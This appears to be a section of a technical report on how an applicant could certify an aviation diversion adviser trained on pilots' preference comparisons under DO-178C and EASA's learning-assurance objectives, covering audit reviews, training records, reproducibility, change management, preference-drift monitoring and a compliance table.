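In the US, a project can have up to four reviews. The authority may combine or skip some if the applicant is experienced, or delegate them to engineers it has authorised.

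| Review | Usual timing | What the auditors examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Before development | Whether the plans, if followed, would satisfy DO-178C |
| 2. Development | When about half of the requirements, design and code exist | Trace links, and whether developers follow the plans |
| 3. Verification | When about half of the tests are complete | Test cases, results and coverage |
| 4. Final | When the software is finished | Earlier findings, open problem reports and the final summary |

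In the second review, auditors sample the trace links in both directions. If 5% of the links are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrong link about 95% of the time. If only one link in 1,000 is wrong, the same sample will probably contain no wrong links. Sampling shows whether the developers' process works, and the developers remain responsible for each link.

Developers open a problem report for each fault found and close it only after they have fixed the fault and repeated the affected tests. Projects often finish with some reports still open. The applicant must then assess how each remaining fault could affect the aircraft, and will struggle to justify leaving a report open if the fault could contribute to a major failure condition.

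The last document is the software accomplishment summary. It compares the finished work with the plan, explains any deviations, lists the open problem reports and identifies the exact version that the applicant wants approved.

### Where the comparisons fit in

EASA wants the applicant's plans to include a learning assurance plan, so the first review can cover the adviser's rating guidelines and rater protocol. The second review is too late for this because it takes place once half of the development work exists. By then, the pilots may have finished their 20,000 judgments, and a fault in their screen would affect every one. The applicant could propose an extra review after the first 1,000 judgments. In its September conference paper, EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges to avoid finding such problems late.

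Problem reports need adjusting too. If a ranking breaks one of the six requirements, developers can treat it as an ordinary fault. If it breaks none but a test pilot still objects, someone must decide whether pilots simply disagree or the specification lacks a requirement.

Fixing the reward model also requires more retesting than fixing conventional code. A programmer can change one line of code and use the trace links to find the tests to repeat. Retraining can change all 6,209 of the reward model's weights, so the applicant has to repeat every test, including those the model passed before.

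### Records an auditor needs

EASA applies ordinary configuration management to learned components. The applicant gives each item an identity and a version, controls changes to it and archives it. The items include the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data. For the adviser, the list should be longer:

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
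|---|---|
| How the applicant recruited and instructed each pilot | Whether the group is qualified and varied |
| Every version of the rating guidelines, with dates | Which question each pilot answered |
| Every raw comparison, with the screen the pilot saw | Whether the model received the same information |
| Discarded comparisons, with reasons | Whether the exclusions favoured one kind of answer |
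| The split between training, validation and testing | Whether a test pilot's choices reached training |
| Training settings and random seeds, including failed runs | Whether the applicant picked a lucky run |
| The reward model, starting policy and τ behind each policy | Which policies inherit an error in the comparisons |

A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The file should explain the training settings as well as list them. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) cites a review of 329 publications that found developers seldom justify such choices in a form regulators would accept.

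Guideline versions can matter as much as software versions. Suppose pilots made 6,000 of the training comparisons under guidelines that asked only for "the better diversion", and 10,000 under a second version that told them to ignore the airline's costs. Because each comparison is recorded with its guideline version, the applicant can investigate the 0.8 bonus for an airline base by training a separate model on each group. If the bonus were 1.4 under the first version and 0.44 under the second, most of it would come from the vague wording of the first guidelines, and the applicant could have pilots repeat those 6,000 comparisons. Without the version numbers, the bonus would look like a preference that pilots held under both versions.

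In Version 2, the records must link each policy to a reward model, and each reward model to its comparisons and guidelines. If the applicant later finds 500 faulty comparisons, it can identify every policy they influenced. It should then retrain from weights that were never trained on them. Deleting the comparisons and continuing from the old weights is unreliable, because those weights still reflect them.

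These records also contain the opinions of identifiable people. EASA asks applicants to comply with data protection law and involve their data protection officer. The applicant could replace each pilot's name with a code. It should also agree in advance what happens if a pilot withdraws, because having to delete that pilot's judgments would make it impossible to repeat the original training exactly.

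Software may help with the paperwork. Ryan lists Xcert AI, a system that assists engineers with certification requirements, among the finalists in EASA's September competition. An applicant that used such a system to build trace links would still need people to check them.

### What the applicant can repeat

EASA asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible, while *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* uses the looser phrase "acceptably repeatable". Whether the adviser's training meets either standard depends on which step the applicant repeats.

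| Step repeated | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Run the frozen model on the test set | The same scores, within the stated tolerance |
| Retrain the reward model with the same data, settings, seed, software and computer | The same weights, if the computer adds numbers in a fixed order |
| Retrain it with another seed | Different weights and mostly the same rankings |
| Retrain the policy with another seed | Possibly quite different plans, because early differences change what the policy tries next |
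| Ask the same pilots again | Some different choices |
| Ask new pilots | A different sample of opinion |

EASA also wants an analysis of how training responds to random starting values, replaced data and labelling errors. The applicant could train 20 copies of the reward model with different seeds and count how often they disagree about the top airport in 10,000 simulated diversions. It should keep all 20 on file. If the copies are equally good and the applicant submits whichever scores best on the 2,000 test comparisons, luck could inflate the reported accuracy by up to about 1.5 percentage points on average. The applicant should instead use the validation set to choose which copy to submit.

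Asking the same pilots again would not reproduce the training labels exactly. The rater protocol allows pilots to reverse up to 15% of the choices they first called clear. If that rate held for the whole training set, about 2,400 of the 16,000 labels would change.

The applicant can test whether this matters without paying for another 16,000 judgments, by reversing a random 15% of the recorded choices and retraining. This is a harsher test than asking the pilots again. If a pilot has a settled preference but answers wrongly by mistake 8% of the time, the answers from two rounds will differ about 15% of the time, even though only 8% of the answers in each round are mistakes. The random reversals would raise that share to about 21%. If the rankings barely change, a second round of questions would probably not change them much either, provided the mistakes are random and the pilots have not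 changed their views.

An auditor can therefore use the recorded comparisons to recalculate everything that follows, but cannot recreate the sessions that produced them. The authority could send someone to watch a few of those sessions, as it might witness a flight test.

### Which changes reopen which evidence

After approval, an applicant may want to reuse most of its evidence for the next release. EASA describes four kinds of change and lists the objectives to revisit for each. The final checks that the data and verification work are complete apply to all four.

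| Kind of change | EASA's example or description | Main work to repeat | Main evidence that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Use at another airport | ODD, data, training results and tests | Data quality requirements, model design |
| Application | A new function | Nearly everything | Little |
| Development environment | A newer training framework | Training, tests and conversion | ODD and data |
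| Inference platform | A new computer aboard | Conversion and tests on the new computer | ODD, data and training |

None of these categories explicitly covers a change in who supplies the labels or in the question they answer. The next table applies the categories to updates of the adviser, and its last column marks which classifications are the author's judgment.

| Update to the adviser | Evidence to reopen | Basis |
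|---|---|---|
| Retraining with newer software on the same comparisons | Training, tests and conversion | EASA: development environment |
| New polar routes | ODD, comparisons, training and tests | EASA: installation |
| The same polar routes | Validation of the six requirements | Author's judgment |
| New raters under the same guidelines | Rater records, agreement, data checks, training and tests | Author's judgment |
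| Revised guidelines | Requirements, comparisons, training and test judgments | Author's judgment, by analogy with a new application |
| A new reward model for Version 2 | Training and every test of each policy trained on it | Author's judgment |

EASA expects no new validation of requirements when only the installation changes. That makes sense for a runway detector at a second airport, but polar routes could involve a factor missing from the adviser's specification. An airport may have a long runway and a clinic but no heated building for 300 passengers at −40 °C. None of the six requirements covers shelter, so pilots and safety engineers should review them again.

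Revising the guidelines has wider effects because it changes what "better" means. If the new version requires pilots to consider passengers' delay, the old test comparisons reflect a different standard. A correctly retrained model could score worse on them, so the applicant needs new test judgments to find out whether it has improved.

A higher DAL would also require records that the lower level did not. EASA allows an applicant to produce these by reverse engineering, which can recover a missing design description from a finished program but not a pilot's reasons for choosing an airport three years ago. An applicant that starts with a restricted adviser at DAL D and hopes to reach DAL C should therefore record the comparisons to DAL C standards from the first session.

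### Detecting a change in pilots' preferences

EASA asks the applicant to decide before approval what data the system will record, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. The airline uses the recordings to monitor safe use, the applicant uses them to check its design assumptions, and investigators use them to reconstruct accidents. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes practical guidance for in-service assurance as vague or dependent on processes run by developers and operators.

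EASA's example of drift is a change in the system's inputs. If medical cases rose from 25% to 40% of diversions, the change would appear in the adviser's records. A change in preferences is harder to detect, because pilots can receive the same information as before and choose differently.

The obvious measure is how often crews fly to the adviser's top-ranked airport. Suppose 200 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year and divert once per 1,000 hours, which gives 600 diversions a year, and crews normally accept the top-ranked airport 85% of the time. Chance alone would move that yearly rate by up to about 3 percentage points in either direction, so a fall to 80% would stand out. For the 150 medical diversions, chance would move the rate by up to about 6 points, so the same fall could easily be due to chance.

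Acceptance is also an ambiguous signal. Crews may follow the adviser out of habit after their own views have changed, or reject a good suggestion because a dispatcher has newer information. When crews choose another airport, the system should record their reason. Where workload allows, it should also record which airport they favoured before they saw the ranking.

The rater protocol repeats the common pairs with new pilots every two years, which gives cleaner evidence if those pilots have not seen the adviser's answers. Suppose 29 of 40 pilots chose airport A the first time and 20 of 40 choose it in the repeat. A shift of that size would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 25 common pairs, the applicant should expect roughly one such shift even if nobody has changed their mind, so it should look for a pattern across pairs. It could also bring back half of the original pilots. If their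 answers have moved in the same direction as the new pilots' answers, a difference in recruitment is a less likely cause.

### The applicant's organisation and staff

EASA also has provisions for the organisation, which should assess safety continuously from operating data and resolve the problems it finds. The organisation should set up an AI ethics review board and give suppliers, users and workers a way to report vulnerabilities or bias. It should make safety-related AI systems auditable by outside parties, including the approving authority. So if a contractor recruits the adviser's raters, the applicant needs a contract that gives auditors access to the contractor's raw records.

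Under its competence provisions, EASA wants all personnel, including top management, to have awareness training on subjects such as basic AI concepts, human factors and safety management. Instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors need it too, and organisations operating AI systems should ensure that users' licences account for the technology. Staff who run rating sessions for the adviser need particular training, because a casual remark such as "most captains pick the closer one" could influence a whole group of raters.

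EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts require independent assessment. An experienced software auditor can check version numbers and random seeds, but may need a statistician to judge the sampling and a pilot to judge the questions on the screen.

Some of these provisions may become binding. EASA has to reflect the AI Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight in aviation rules, and Waller's slides list the ethics board and staff training provisions alongside those articles.

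### A compliance table for the diversion adviser

The table takes 15 objectives from EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2. It assumes that all 15 apply at DAL C, that the authority accepts training on comparisons as supervised learning, and that the applicant has completed the work described so far with good results. Issue 2 does not cover reinforcement learning, so the table applies the objectives to Version 2 by analogy.

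"Met" means ordinary evidence is enough. "Met by argument" means the authority would have to accept an interpretation or a substitute. The objectives come from EASA, and every verdict and reason is the author's judgment.

| EASA objective | Version 1 (author's judgment) | Version 2 (author's judgment) | Reason (author's judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-01: assess safety | Met by argument | Met by argument | The limit of one bad result in 100 diversions relies on credit for how rarely crews divert |
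| SA-03: set thresholds for in-service monitoring | Met by argument | Met by argument | A modest change in medical diversions may take more than a year to show |
| DA-01: plan learning assurance | Met | Met by argument | Version 2 needs extra steps for reinforcement learning |
| DA-03: define the ODD | Met | Met | Both versions use listed inputs with stated ranges |
| DA-07: validate requirements | Met by argument | Not met | Specialists can review ranking rules, but Version 2's plans can go wrong in ways nobody listed |
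| DM-02-SL: check labels | Met by argument | Met by argument | Records show what pilots chose, but no fact shows that they chose well |
| DM-06: separate the data sets | Met | Met by argument | Version 2 generates its own training plans, so hidden emergencies must serve as its test set |
| DM-07: verify the data | Met by argument | Not met | Experts can judge coverage of the ODD, but training takes Version 2 beyond the plans pilots compared |
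| LM-03: qualify the training environment | Met | Met by argument | Version 2's training also depends on the reward model's scores |
| LM-04: give generalisation bounds | Met by argument | Met by argument | The usable bounds come from tests that treat pilots' verdicts as correct |
| LM-07-SL: show that training is reproducible | Met | Met by argument | Small differences can grow as Version 2 generates new plans |
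| LM-10: test against requirements | Met by argument | Met by argument | Programs check most requirements, and pilots' opinions supply the expected answers for the rest |
| CM-01: manage configurations | Met | Met | The applicant can archive every file in the chain |
| EXP-04: indicate confidence in the output | Not met | Not met | A predicted share of 52% may mean divided pilots or an unfamiliar flight |
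| EXP-06: monitor output performance | Not met | Not met | The monitor catches broken limits but misses legal, poor advice |

The applicant could improve the EXP-04 entry for Version 1 by carrying five separately trained copies of the reward model and warning the crew when the copies disagree. The entry would then probably be only "met by argument", since copies trained on the same comparisons can share the same gaps. EXP-06 has no similar onboard fix. The applicant could offer pilot reviews of a sample of real diversions afterwards, but the authority would have to accept these in place of in-flight monitoring.

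If an authority decided that pilots' choices cannot serve as labels, the evidence for DM-02-SL would fail. The evidence for LM-04 and LM-10 would fail too, because both use additional pilot judgments to decide whether the component is right.
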